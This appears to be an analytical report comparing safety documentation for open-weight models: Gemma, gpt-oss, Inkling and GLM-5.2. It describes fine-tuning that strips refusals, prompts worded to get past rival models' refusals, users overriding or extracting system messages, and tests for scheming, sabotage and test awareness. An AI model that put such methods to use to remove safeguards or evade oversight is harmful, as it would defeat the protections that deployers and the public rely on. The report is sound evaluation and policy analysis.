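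Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. That report should be informative, because Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated an earlier version "high risk" before mitigations and "moderate or lower" only after them. If any mitigations behind the open model's rating run outside its weights, people who download the model can leave them out.

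## Gemma: safety documentation under a changing licence

When Google began publishing open weights, it was more candid than Meta. Gemma is its family of small open-weight models, built with the technology behind its closed Gemini models. In the first technical report, *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's Gemma Team writes that it cannot prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes, even though the terms of use forbid this. Llama's documentation contains no such acknowledgement that safeguards can be removed.

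### What Google conceded in 2024

The team also acknowledges that Gemma would be released without the output filtering that a provider can apply when it offers a model through an API. It says it emphasised safety because the release could not be reversed. It adds that nobody had yet defined the harms of open models well or established a framework for evaluating them.

Google released the models anyway because it concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. More capable systems were already accessible, so the team expected Gemma to have a "negligible effect" on overall AI risk. It also expected Gemma to be useful for research, auditing and product development.

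The first ground, an argument from marginal risk, was plausible for models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. But the team didn't support it with any test of a modified Gemma, and anyone releasing a later model can make the same argument by pointing to earlier releases. The team seems to have expected the argument to weaken, since it mentions longer testing, staggered releases and other forms of access as options for more capable models.

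### Fewer results for more capable models

Google published its most informative safety results a few months later, in *Gemma 2* (2024). They cover tests of hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the resources to run them. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contain much less safety information.

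| Subject | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of Google's content policies | "Significantly lower", no rate | "Significantly low", no rate | "Minimal", and fewer than earlier Gemma models, no rate |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | "Low", no score | "Low", no score | No result |
| Hacking challenges solved | 34 of 76 easier ones; 1 of 13 and 0 of 13 in two harder sets | No result | No result |
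| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | No result | No result |
| Persuasion | Several experiments with human participants | No result | No result |

The Gemma 2 figures come close to a capability statement. They include comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 62 of the 76 easier hacking challenges. In one experiment, Gemma 2 persuaded 34% of participants to click a suspicious link, compared with 36% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, Google tested Gemma 2 as released, so the figures are not a worst-case estimate.

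Google argues in the Gemma 3 report that thorough testing of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about weaker ones. It therefore ran a "streamlined" set of tests on Gemma 3 and kept in-depth testing for models that might pose a heightened risk. This is reasonable for capabilities, provided the testers got past the stronger model's refusals, because a weaker model probably can't help with an attack if the stronger one couldn't. The reasoning does not extend to refusals, since a weaker model may well refuse harmful requests less reliably. Readers also have to rely on results for a stronger model that the report does not identify.

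Google made an exception for Gemma 3 by publishing a finding on its weapons-related knowledge, because the model had improved in science and mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the largest Gemma 2 model scored 34.3%, the largest Gemma 3 model 42.4%, and the largest Gemma 4 model 84.3%. Part of the latest gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons before answering, which deployers and attackers can also use. The 42-point rise from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is a stronger reason to publish such a finding than the 8-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

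Google may well have run the test. It says that Gemma 4 underwent the same safety evaluations as its Gemini models, and that the company upheld its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models. But readers cannot tell from the Gemma 4 report what the evaluations found.

Newer Gemma documentation also contains fewer warnings specific to open weights. The Gemma 3 report still describes the release of weights as irreversible, but its safety section no longer warns of malicious fine-tuning. The Gemma 4 safety section mentions neither irreversibility nor malicious fine-tuning, and it drops the claim of a negligible effect on risk. Google now writes only that it shares models when it is confident the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks. Its documentation has moved down one rung on the ladder of four statements, while its models have become far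 more capable.

### What the Gemma 4 tests covered

In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind reports automated and human evaluations against its content policies, all run without safety filters. The Gemma 3 report does not specify whether filters were used. Testing without filters suits open-weight models better than Meta's practice of testing Llama with a filter attached.

The coverage has gaps, though. Google gives its results for text and image inputs, but three of the five Gemma 4 models also accept audio. It advertises support for more than 35 languages but does not say which languages the safety tests used. The Gemma 3 policy list included medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus and the disclosure of harmful personal information. Neither is on the Gemma 4 list, so a firm building a health chatbot cannot assume that the reported improvements cover bad medical advice.

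The same card accompanies the pre-trained version of the largest model, which has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and Google's policies. The benchmark scores are for the instruction-tuned version, and the safety results presumably are too. A person who downloads the pre-trained version therefore reads on its page that "the model produced minimal policy violations", although this probably doesn't apply to that version.

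### Improvement on an unknown rate

Google reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. It published no violation rate for the new model, Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, so deployers cannot use the reported improvements to estimate how often the new model fails.

Suppose two releasers each halve their model's violation rate, one from 2% to 1% and the other from 20% to 10%. Both can truthfully announce a 50% reduction, but a deployer whose product receives 5,000 harmful requests a month would get about 50 harmful answers from the first model and 500 from the second. If a user rewords a request 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with the first model and 88% with the second.

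The word "minimal" presumably rules out a rate of 10%, but it could mean 1% or 0.01%. For the same deployer, that is the difference between 50 harmful answers a month and one every two months.

A relative result helps a deployer who already runs Gemma 3 decide whether to upgrade. An absolute failure rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the difficulty of the test. Google tested Gemma 2 and 3 with adversarial requests, which would produce more violations than ordinary traffic, and a releaser that used harder tests would look worse than its competitors. A releaser should therefore describe its test and run a competitor's model through it, rather than withhold the rate. Google's own card gives no failure rate for Gemma 4, but Meta's Muse Glimmer card includes one from a privacy test.

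### From Gemma's terms to Apache 2.0

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still govern earlier Gemma models. Anyone who uses these models agrees to follow a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Anyone who passes on a model or a derivative must put the same restrictions into an enforceable agreement and notify the recipients. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy, including derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to do this on a private machine.

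Gemma's terms expressly make its policy part of the agreement, although Chae and colleagues class the policy with those that are separate from a licence. Google also addresses consent by requiring visitors to the Hugging Face page with its *Gemma 3 model card* to log in and accept its licence before they can download the files.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids, among other things, scams, malware, harassment and tracking people without their consent. It also forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters or to make Gemma or a derivative act against the policy. Someone who trained away Gemma 3's refusals to produce forbidden content would therefore have broken the agreement by doing that training, even if they never produced the content.

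Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation released under Apache 2.0, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes. The licence does not restrict what the model can be used for, and Chae and colleagues add that its list of redistribution conditions is exhaustive, which leaves no room for further limits. The licence therefore allows someone to remove Gemma 4's refusals and publish the modified model, provided they include the required notices.

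The licence change matters little for fraud or malware, which are still crimes, and more for harmful uses that are lawful. Tracking people without their consent is legal in some places, where the policy may have been the only rule against using Gemma for it. People tracked there have lost that protection, although it always depended on Google noticing the breach and choosing to act.

Google's earlier Gemma terms supply the model "as is" and make users assume all the risks of using it. Apache 2.0 contains a very similar clause, so users still bear the legal risk, although they no longer promise to avoid harmful uses.

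### What the warnings can still do

Without a binding policy, Google can use the card only to inform and persuade. The card lists "technical limitations", education for developers and users, and mechanisms for reporting misuse as mitigations for malicious use. It doesn't explain what the technical limitations are, and it lists no use policy among its mitigations.

Google can also do less about reported misuse than it could before. With Gemma 3, it could end the offender's right to use the model. With Gemma 4, it can ask a platform to take down a harmful derivative, but it cannot cite a breach of a use restriction. In the technical report, Google commits to monitoring how people use the model. It can monitor public derivatives and products, but not copies on private machines.

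The licence change weakens the advice to deployers less, because that advice never depended on a contract. Google encourages deployers to add content safeguards suited to their product, and it has published some of its own. Google's *Safer and Multimodal*, for example, recommends ShieldGemma 2, a separate image classifier, for screening images that go into a vision model. The Gemma 4 card would give more useful advice on safeguards if it named such a filter and reported how the model performs with it.

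Warnings can also disappear as a model passes between companies. NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), the card on NVIDIA's own hosting site, reproduces Google's table of capability scores and states that Google ran the safety tests without filters. It omits the results of those tests and replaces Google's list of risks and mitigations with general advice, though it links to the original card. NVIDIA places use of the model under its own licence and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information, so a deployer has to work out which terms apply.

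### The case for permissive terms

Permissive terms benefit deployers. The Decoder describes them as giving developers full control over their data, infrastructure and models. Under the earlier terms, a hospital that built a system on Gemma had to accept that Google might allege a breach and demand that it delete the model. The hospital also had to write Google's restrictions into its agreement with anyone who received a derivative. Apache 2.0 removes both burdens, and most corporate lawyers already know the licence.

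Restrictive licences can also hinder safety research. The Gemma Team could not run its own evaluations of Llama 2 in 2024 "due to restrictive licensing", so its table of safety benchmarks compares Gemma only with Mistral 7B. Read literally, Google's ban on circumventing safety filters would apply to a researcher who wanted to measure how easily Gemma's safeguards can be removed.

On balance, the change of licence is defensible. The old terms gave third parties some protection against identifiable companies, though probably not much, and they burdened deployers and researchers who meant no harm. But safety documentation matters more without the contract, and Google published fewer safety results with Gemma 4 than with Gemma 2.

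### A technical report three months after the weights

NVIDIA gives 2 April 2026 as Gemma 4's release date. The technical report followed in July and includes a ranking dated 19 June, so it could not have been finished at launch. For about three months, deployers had the weights and the model card but no full account of how Google built and tested the model.

Most of the report's safety results match the model card almost word for word. The report adds that Google filtered unsafe outputs out of the examples used in later training, and that the company balanced "development speed with targeted safety testing". Neither addition would have changed a deployer's plans much. The more useful new material covers the model's design, memory needs and performance on long inputs.

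Publishing the weights before the report is still a poor order for open models. By July, people were downloading the pre-trained version of the largest model about 800,000 times a month. If the report had disclosed a serious weakness, many deployers would have learned of it after building their products, and Google could not have recalled their copies. The report still did not give deployers a violation rate, a result on weapons-related knowledge, or any test of the model after further training, all of which they had lacked in April.

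## gpt-oss: a published worst-case estimate

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b eight months before Gemma 4 came out. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, or optimise them directly for harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Google had conceded much the same about the first Gemma, but OpenAI also trained its own model further, as an attacker might, tested what it could do, and published the results alongside the release.

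### What refusal rates miss

Developers often estimate an open-weight model's potential for misuse from the share of harmful requests it refuses. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that this rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

One of the biology tests asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and gave it further training in biology, it scored above the experts. Someone who saw only the 0% score might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

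Refusal rates are just as uninformative about hacking, for a different reason. The released model never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests, presumably because the tasks resemble ordinary security exercises. A deployer or policymaker would have to look at how many tasks it solved instead.

### The attacker OpenAI simulated

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with malicious fine-tuning (MFT), its term for training a model further to see how dangerous testers can make it. The researchers made one version that no longer refuses, and trained others to do as well as possible in biology or hacking. They describe the procedure only in outline, to avoid helping attackers. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in which OpenAI tracks severe risks, because they judged the model well short of dangerous there and did not expect further training to change that. They also did not apply MFT to the smaller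 gpt-oss-20b.

The simulated attacker is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. The researchers assume that this attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch. However, a seven-figure budget could cover the computing power. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A real attacker with this much money would probably be held back more by a lack of expertise.

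A generous budget makes the test demanding, but it doesn't show how cheaply someone could do the same damage. The researchers don't report what their experiments cost, or what it cost to remove the refusals alone. OpenAI's model card lists cost estimates as follow-up work. OpenAI therefore disclosed what the modified model could do but largely left out what the modifications would cost. Readers can't tell from the study whether a hobbyist could produce the version without refusals or whether it would take a well-funded group.

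METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, notes that the "worst case" excludes actors with more resources than the simulated attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights. Others could build on that work to cause harm without paying for the retraining.

### Biology: strong on questions, weaker in the laboratory

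The version trained not to refuse had a refusal rate near 0% on unsafe requests and kept its performance on general tests, which was unsurprising given earlier research on open-weight models. OpenAI's main concern was whether the modified model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is at this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

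The researchers compared the modified model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 below High.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss-120b and experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
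|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Above the expert score of about 20% | Lower | About the same as all three |
| Knowledge that usually comes from laboratory experience | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the expert score of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
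| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter. OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b in the study and the release version in the model card, where o3 scores higher on that test as well.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model scored about 3 to 5 percentage points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access, and about the same as o3. The study's abstract states that the modified model underperforms o3, which fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's. According to the card, SecureBio's assessment, which also included longer tasks and manual testing, found the modified model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

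The results reasonably support the conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was not far beyond the models people could already use. But a score similar to o3's does not imply a similar risk, because OpenAI still controls access to o3.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss-120b's initial training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources. The study's researchers expected this to make the model weaker in biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. But after they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well. Casper and colleagues contrast this with other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced dangerous biological knowledge, and suggest that the details of the filtering matter. A deployer or policymaker therefore should not take a developer's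 statement that it filtered the training data as evidence that a modified model would lack the knowledge.

### Hacking: little gain from further training

OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability in two ways. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the harder "cyber range" tests, it has to carry out a whole multi-step operation in a simulated network.

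Further training slightly improved the score on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3. In the five simulated networks, none of the models, including o3, completed the operation unaided.

The researchers also tried other ways to get higher scores from the model, but none added more than four points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system can hardly make that many attempts, but the researchers acknowledge that someone searching publicly available code for weaknesses on their own machine can.

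Most failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. This helps explain why further training on hacking added so little, since OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for tasks of this general kind. It also means better software for guiding the model through long tasks might improve its results without any change to the weights.

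OpenAI concluded that even the modified model was below High in both biology and hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. The evidence on hacking seems stronger for that time, because every model failed the more realistic tests completely.

### Rivals tested without the same training

OpenAI gave its own model extra training but tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without it. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, the rivals also lacked the web access that the modified gpt-oss-120b had. OpenAI says in the web edition of the card that it used specially worded prompts to get past the rivals' refusals on the long-form biology questions. That removes one source of unfairness on that test, but the rivals still lacked the extra training.

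The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with the rival models, as the researchers acknowledge, and probably overstates how much gpt-oss-120b adds. If DeepSeek R1-0528 would have gained five points from the same treatment, the lead of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests would disappear. This error favors caution in deciding whether to release gpt-oss-120b. But a policymaker who wants to know how dangerous existing open-weight models are should treat the rivals' scores as too low.

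OpenAI claims in the card that, on most tests, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss-120b. The results in the table support this for three of the four biology tests. On the fourth, which covers unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss-120b beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin even before modification. This test is arguably the most informative of the four, because none of the models can have learned the answers from the internet. But it includes only 52 procedures and OpenAI designed it, so it doesn't overturn the general conclusion. It does make "a small amount" of additional risk a more accurate description than none, and the researchers use a similar phrase.

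Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to fine-tune or run. The researchers assume that scores alone determine marginal risk, but acknowledge that these factors could also matter. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If an equally capable rival needed several such processors, gpt-oss-120b would make the same capability available to more people.

The conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI says they raised the level of open models so much that gpt-oss-120b no longer advanced it significantly. The same model would probably have looked like a larger step if it had been released earlier. The researchers warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually bring open-weight models to High, so they recommend considering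 absolute risk as well.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before release. METR could only suggest ways to strengthen the attack or tests to add, and only those that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The material it initially received included early results for a modified o4-mini, not for gpt-oss-120b.

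METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned the test on published laboratory procedures. According to METR, this test was especially important because OpenAI's o3, which was close to High, had outscored experts on the other three biology tests but not on this one. A mistake in it could therefore have changed how OpenAI classified a model.

OpenAI acted on much of the advice. It added training material closer to that test, corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance, and separately reported the model's performance with its refusals removed. These changes probably made the final study a harder test of gpt-oss-120b.

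METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The card gives only combined figures for all the reviewers, which show that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. METR's figure of nine may come from that combined count of urgent recommendations. This discrepancy matters less than OpenAI's omission of eight of the 11 recommendations it didn't act on. OpenAI does explain why it rejected the other three, which were urgent.

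METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR reports that this process did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. When discussing how OpenAI responded to a request for clearer criteria, METR had compared the published study with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit, but it concerned the subject on which METR remained dissatisfied.

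### An unpublished threshold

That subject was the definition of High. METR had asked OpenAI to specify which results would put a model in that category, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, likely attackers, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had set them.

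OpenAI publishes reference points for individual tests, such as the expert score of 36.4% on unpublished procedures, but readers cannot tell how the company combines them. The modified model exceeded the experts on the long-form questions and fell short on both tests of laboratory procedures. OpenAI evidently thought the shortfall more important, and there is a good case for this, since a novice who can't work out why an experiment failed will have trouble completing it. Someone who gave more weight to the long-form questions might reach a different conclusion. Without the thresholds, nobody outside the company can check how close the decision was.

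OpenAI may have reasons to keep some details private. If it published the exact questions and answers, for instance, later models could learn them in training. Publishing a pass mark carries much less of that risk. METR suggests that developers share their thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before running the tests. Doing so would have let others examine the "below High" claim.

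### What a deployer learns

The MFT study is mainly useful to people deciding whether to release a model or whether such releases need rules. Policymakers can learn from it roughly what a skilled attacker could have done with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 in two areas of severe risk, and how this compared with other models. The study is less useful to third parties at risk of fraud or harassment because it includes no tests of those harms. An offender may need only a model of ordinary ability that no longer refuses to cause them.

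The worst-case estimate changes little for a deployer who uses the original weights, because the deployer's customers cannot retrain the model. But the version without refusals kept its general abilities, so ordinary performance tests would not reveal that someone had altered a derivative model in this way. A company that downloads a derivative of gpt-oss therefore needs to test the model's refusals separately.

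The rest of the card is more useful to deployers because it contains figures for the models as released. The table shows some of them, with o4-mini for comparison.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to known methods of evading refusals, for requests about non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Safe responses to requests about non-violent illicit acts, in realistic conversations | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
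| Obeys the system message when a user tries to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Keeps the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Wrong answers to factual questions about people, without web access | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

In the third test, users overrode the system message 22% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and 36% with gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 8% for o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that developers may be less able to prevent misuse through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. Deployers can respond by adding a filter or keeping sensitive information out of the system message.

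OpenAI also warns deployers not to show users the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, without first filtering or summarising it. The company deliberately did not train the model to make this text look acceptable, so that deployers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The text may therefore contain false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's policies.

The six-person firm that wanted to build a health chatbot in Swahili would learn more from this card than from Llama 4's. On a general knowledge test in Swahili, gpt-oss-120b scored 72.3% at its highest setting for reasoning effort and 59.9% at its lowest, and gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% and 46.2%. Saving money with a smaller model or less reasoning could therefore make the chatbot much less accurate. The firm would also find scores for health conversations and a statement that the models do not replace a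 medical professional. It still wouldn't find a refusal rate in Swahili, and its chatbot couldn't interpret patients' photographs because the models accept only text.

OpenAI suggests that developers who need stronger resistance to evasion can fine-tune the models for it. However, the card does not measure how harmless fine-tuning, such as training on the firm's health conversations, affects the existing refusals. OpenAI measured what a determined attacker could do with millions of dollars, but for most deployers, an ordinary training run that accidentally weakens a safeguard is the more likely problem. OpenAI could have tested for this with a small fraction of the effort it spent on the attacker test.

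The card gives deployers much the same responsibilities as Meta does. OpenAI writes that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its own products. It called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because others would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. But OpenAI supplies more of the figures deployers need for this work than Meta does.

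### Reusing the estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two open-weight models it made by training the gpt-oss models further. They classify content according to a written policy that the deployer supplies, so they can be used as external safeguards. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that this training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data, and that OpenAI's earlier worst-case estimate therefore "cross applies" to the new models.

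This is sensible, though limited. Training a model to sort content is unlikely to teach it more about pathogens than OpenAI's deliberate attempt did. An attacker could also start from the original gpt-oss-120b, which was already public, so the new release added little risk. OpenAI did run new safety tests on the models as chatbots. It does not recommend using them this way, but recognises that nobody can prevent it when the weights are open.

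The estimate covers what an attacker could do with the new models. It provides no evidence that they work well as filters, which deployers need to know. Fortune (2025) reported that some security experts feared the release could create new vulnerabilities and give companies a false sense of security. A deployer who reads that the worst-case estimate also applies to the new models might easily take it as general reassurance about the product.

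### How long the estimate stays valid

The case for reusing the estimate also depends on it still being sound, and the two releases were less than three months apart. Copies of gpt-oss-120b will remain in use for years with the same weights, while attackers' methods change.

OpenAI has described its results in two ways that seem to conflict. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace, one of the study's lead researchers, saying the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the possible harms. In the card, OpenAI warns that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better supporting software or better ways of drawing out a model's abilities could raise them substantially. Both descriptions can be fair if they refer to different times. The study may come close to the most an attacker could have achieved with the methods of August 2025 and still underestimate what an attacker can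 achieve a year or two later.

The researchers identify several ways the model's performance could be improved. Their training data was small and covered some skills poorly, and their supporting software was simple. An attacker might also combine several models or restore some of the knowledge OpenAI filtered out. Better software could probably fix the model's mismanagement of long hacking tasks more easily than its other weaknesses. Casper and colleagues add that a little further training, or more reasoning at the time of use, can raise a model's performance well above what was advertised, and that researchers poorly understand this untapped capability in open-weight models.

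Meanwhile, the marginal risk tends to shrink because newer open models overtake the old one. An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to choose gpt-oss-120b if a more capable model is available to download. So the absolute estimate tends to become too low over time, and the marginal estimate too high. A developer that later cites only the marginal risk could truthfully report that the risk from its model has fallen, even though the model has become more useful to attackers.

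A worst-case estimate holds for longer when the model scores further below the danger threshold. For example, a hypothetical model scores 54 on a test with a threshold of 60, and better methods add two points every six months. It would reach the threshold after 18 months, with no change to its weights. At the same rate, a model that scored 40 would take five years. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can estimate how long gpt-oss-120b would take to reach them. This is perhaps the most serious consequence of keeping them private, because an irreversible release needs a margin large enough to cover years of progress.

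The published conclusions have changed little. The web edition of the card still has its original date. The researchers revised the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They had originally written that the results contributed to the decision to release the model, but now write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is "limited". The original wording was safer, because the new wording is a claim about harm in the world, while most of the tests are harmless substitutes for individual steps in an attack.

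OpenAI could keep the estimate useful by repeating it when methods improve noticeably and stating in the model card when it last did so. If a new estimate were worse, OpenAI could warn hosting platforms and the people who defend against biological threats and cyberattacks. Other developers would also learn how much safety margin to leave before publishing their own weights.

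## Open releases of 2026: Inkling, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, eleven months after OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a smaller version on 30 July. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a company post of 31 July, describes the testing behind both releases. This included a fine-tuning study of the models' worst-case capability, based on a framework the company credits to OpenAI. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose, but unlike OpenAI, it published no scores from the study.

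### Inkling's tests and their missing scores

Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling.

| Subject of the test | Tester | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and of hacking, and ability to apply it | Thinking Machines | In line with other open-weight models, no scores |
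| Direct requests for harmful content, and misuse when the model can operate tools | Thinking Machines | In line with other open-weight models, no scores |
| Harmful requests paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages, as text, images and audio | Thinking Machines | In line with other open-weight models, no scores |
| Breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model | Scale AI | No scores |
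| Conversations with vulnerable users about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety | Handshake AI | No scores |
| CBRN and hacking capabilities | FAR.AI | No scores |
| Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested | Apollo Research | No scores |
| Worst-case capability after fine-tuning | Thinking Machines | No scores |

The testing covered a wider range of subjects than OpenAI's worst-case study, which covered only biology and hacking. It also seems to have affected Thinking Machines' release schedule. When the company released Inkling, it held back the smaller model's weights because it was still testing that model (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

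"In line with" could mean that Inkling is slightly below its rivals or slightly above them, and a marginal-risk argument depends on which is true. Readers can find an exception to OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss-120b in the scores OpenAI published, but only Thinking Machines and its testers can check Inkling's results for a similar exception.

Developers can have a reason to withhold such results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that opaque misuse tests may keep hazardous information out of circulation, but also make the findings hard to verify or compare. The concern about hazardous information justifies withholding test questions more than overall scores, and OpenAI had already published several such scores for gpt-oss.

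### What the Inkling card discloses

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports safety scores for Inkling and eight other models on FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS has an adversarial set of harmful requests and a benign set that tests whether a model also refuses harmless ones. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
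|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same score on StrongREJECT but are 42 points apart on the adversarial requests. A developer that reported only StrongREJECT could truthfully present the two models as equally safe. Thinking Machines published results from both tests, including its competitors' scores, which gave deployers a better basis for choosing a model than Google did with Gemma 4.

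The wording around the scores is less careful. Thinking Machines names one residual risk, an "occasional tendency" to comply with role-play and indirectly framed requests. It calls this consistent with any open-weight model, but its own table shows large differences between such models, with Inkling at the top. Inkling also falls 22 points short of a perfect score on adversarial requests, so it probably complies more than occasionally, although the test is meant to be hard.

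This account of residual risk also covers only the released version. Thinking Machines mentions in the card that it tested variants with their refusals suppressed, but it doesn't list the removal of refusals among the remaining risks. In the post, it writes more directly that release is irreversible, that bad actors can use public weights, and that users can remove refusal safeguards. A deployer who reads only the card would miss Thinking Machines' clearest statement that the safeguards can be removed. Inkling's documentation reaches the second rung on the ladder of four statements. It omits the third, the cost of removal, and for the fourth it gives a conclusion without the measurement.

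Thinking Machines gives deployers fairly specific advice. It recommends filters such as Llama Guard, limits on how fast users can send requests, monitoring, and separate tests for each language and group of users. It advises against medical use without further fine-tuning, validation in that field and human oversight. To follow this advice, the firm planning a Swahili health chatbot would have to fine-tune Inkling without any figure for how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens its refusals. Thinking Machines is unusually well placed to measure this because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. The firm also couldn't tell from the card whether Inkling supports Swahili, because the card lists its languages as "English, general multilingual support".

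### GLM-5.2: outsiders supplied the safety results

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI also found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking through hidden instructions.

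Z.ai documents some of its testing in detail. *GLM 5.2 FP8* (2026), its card for a compressed version of the model, gives the time limit per task for one test of tool use and the number of runs behind an average. But Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

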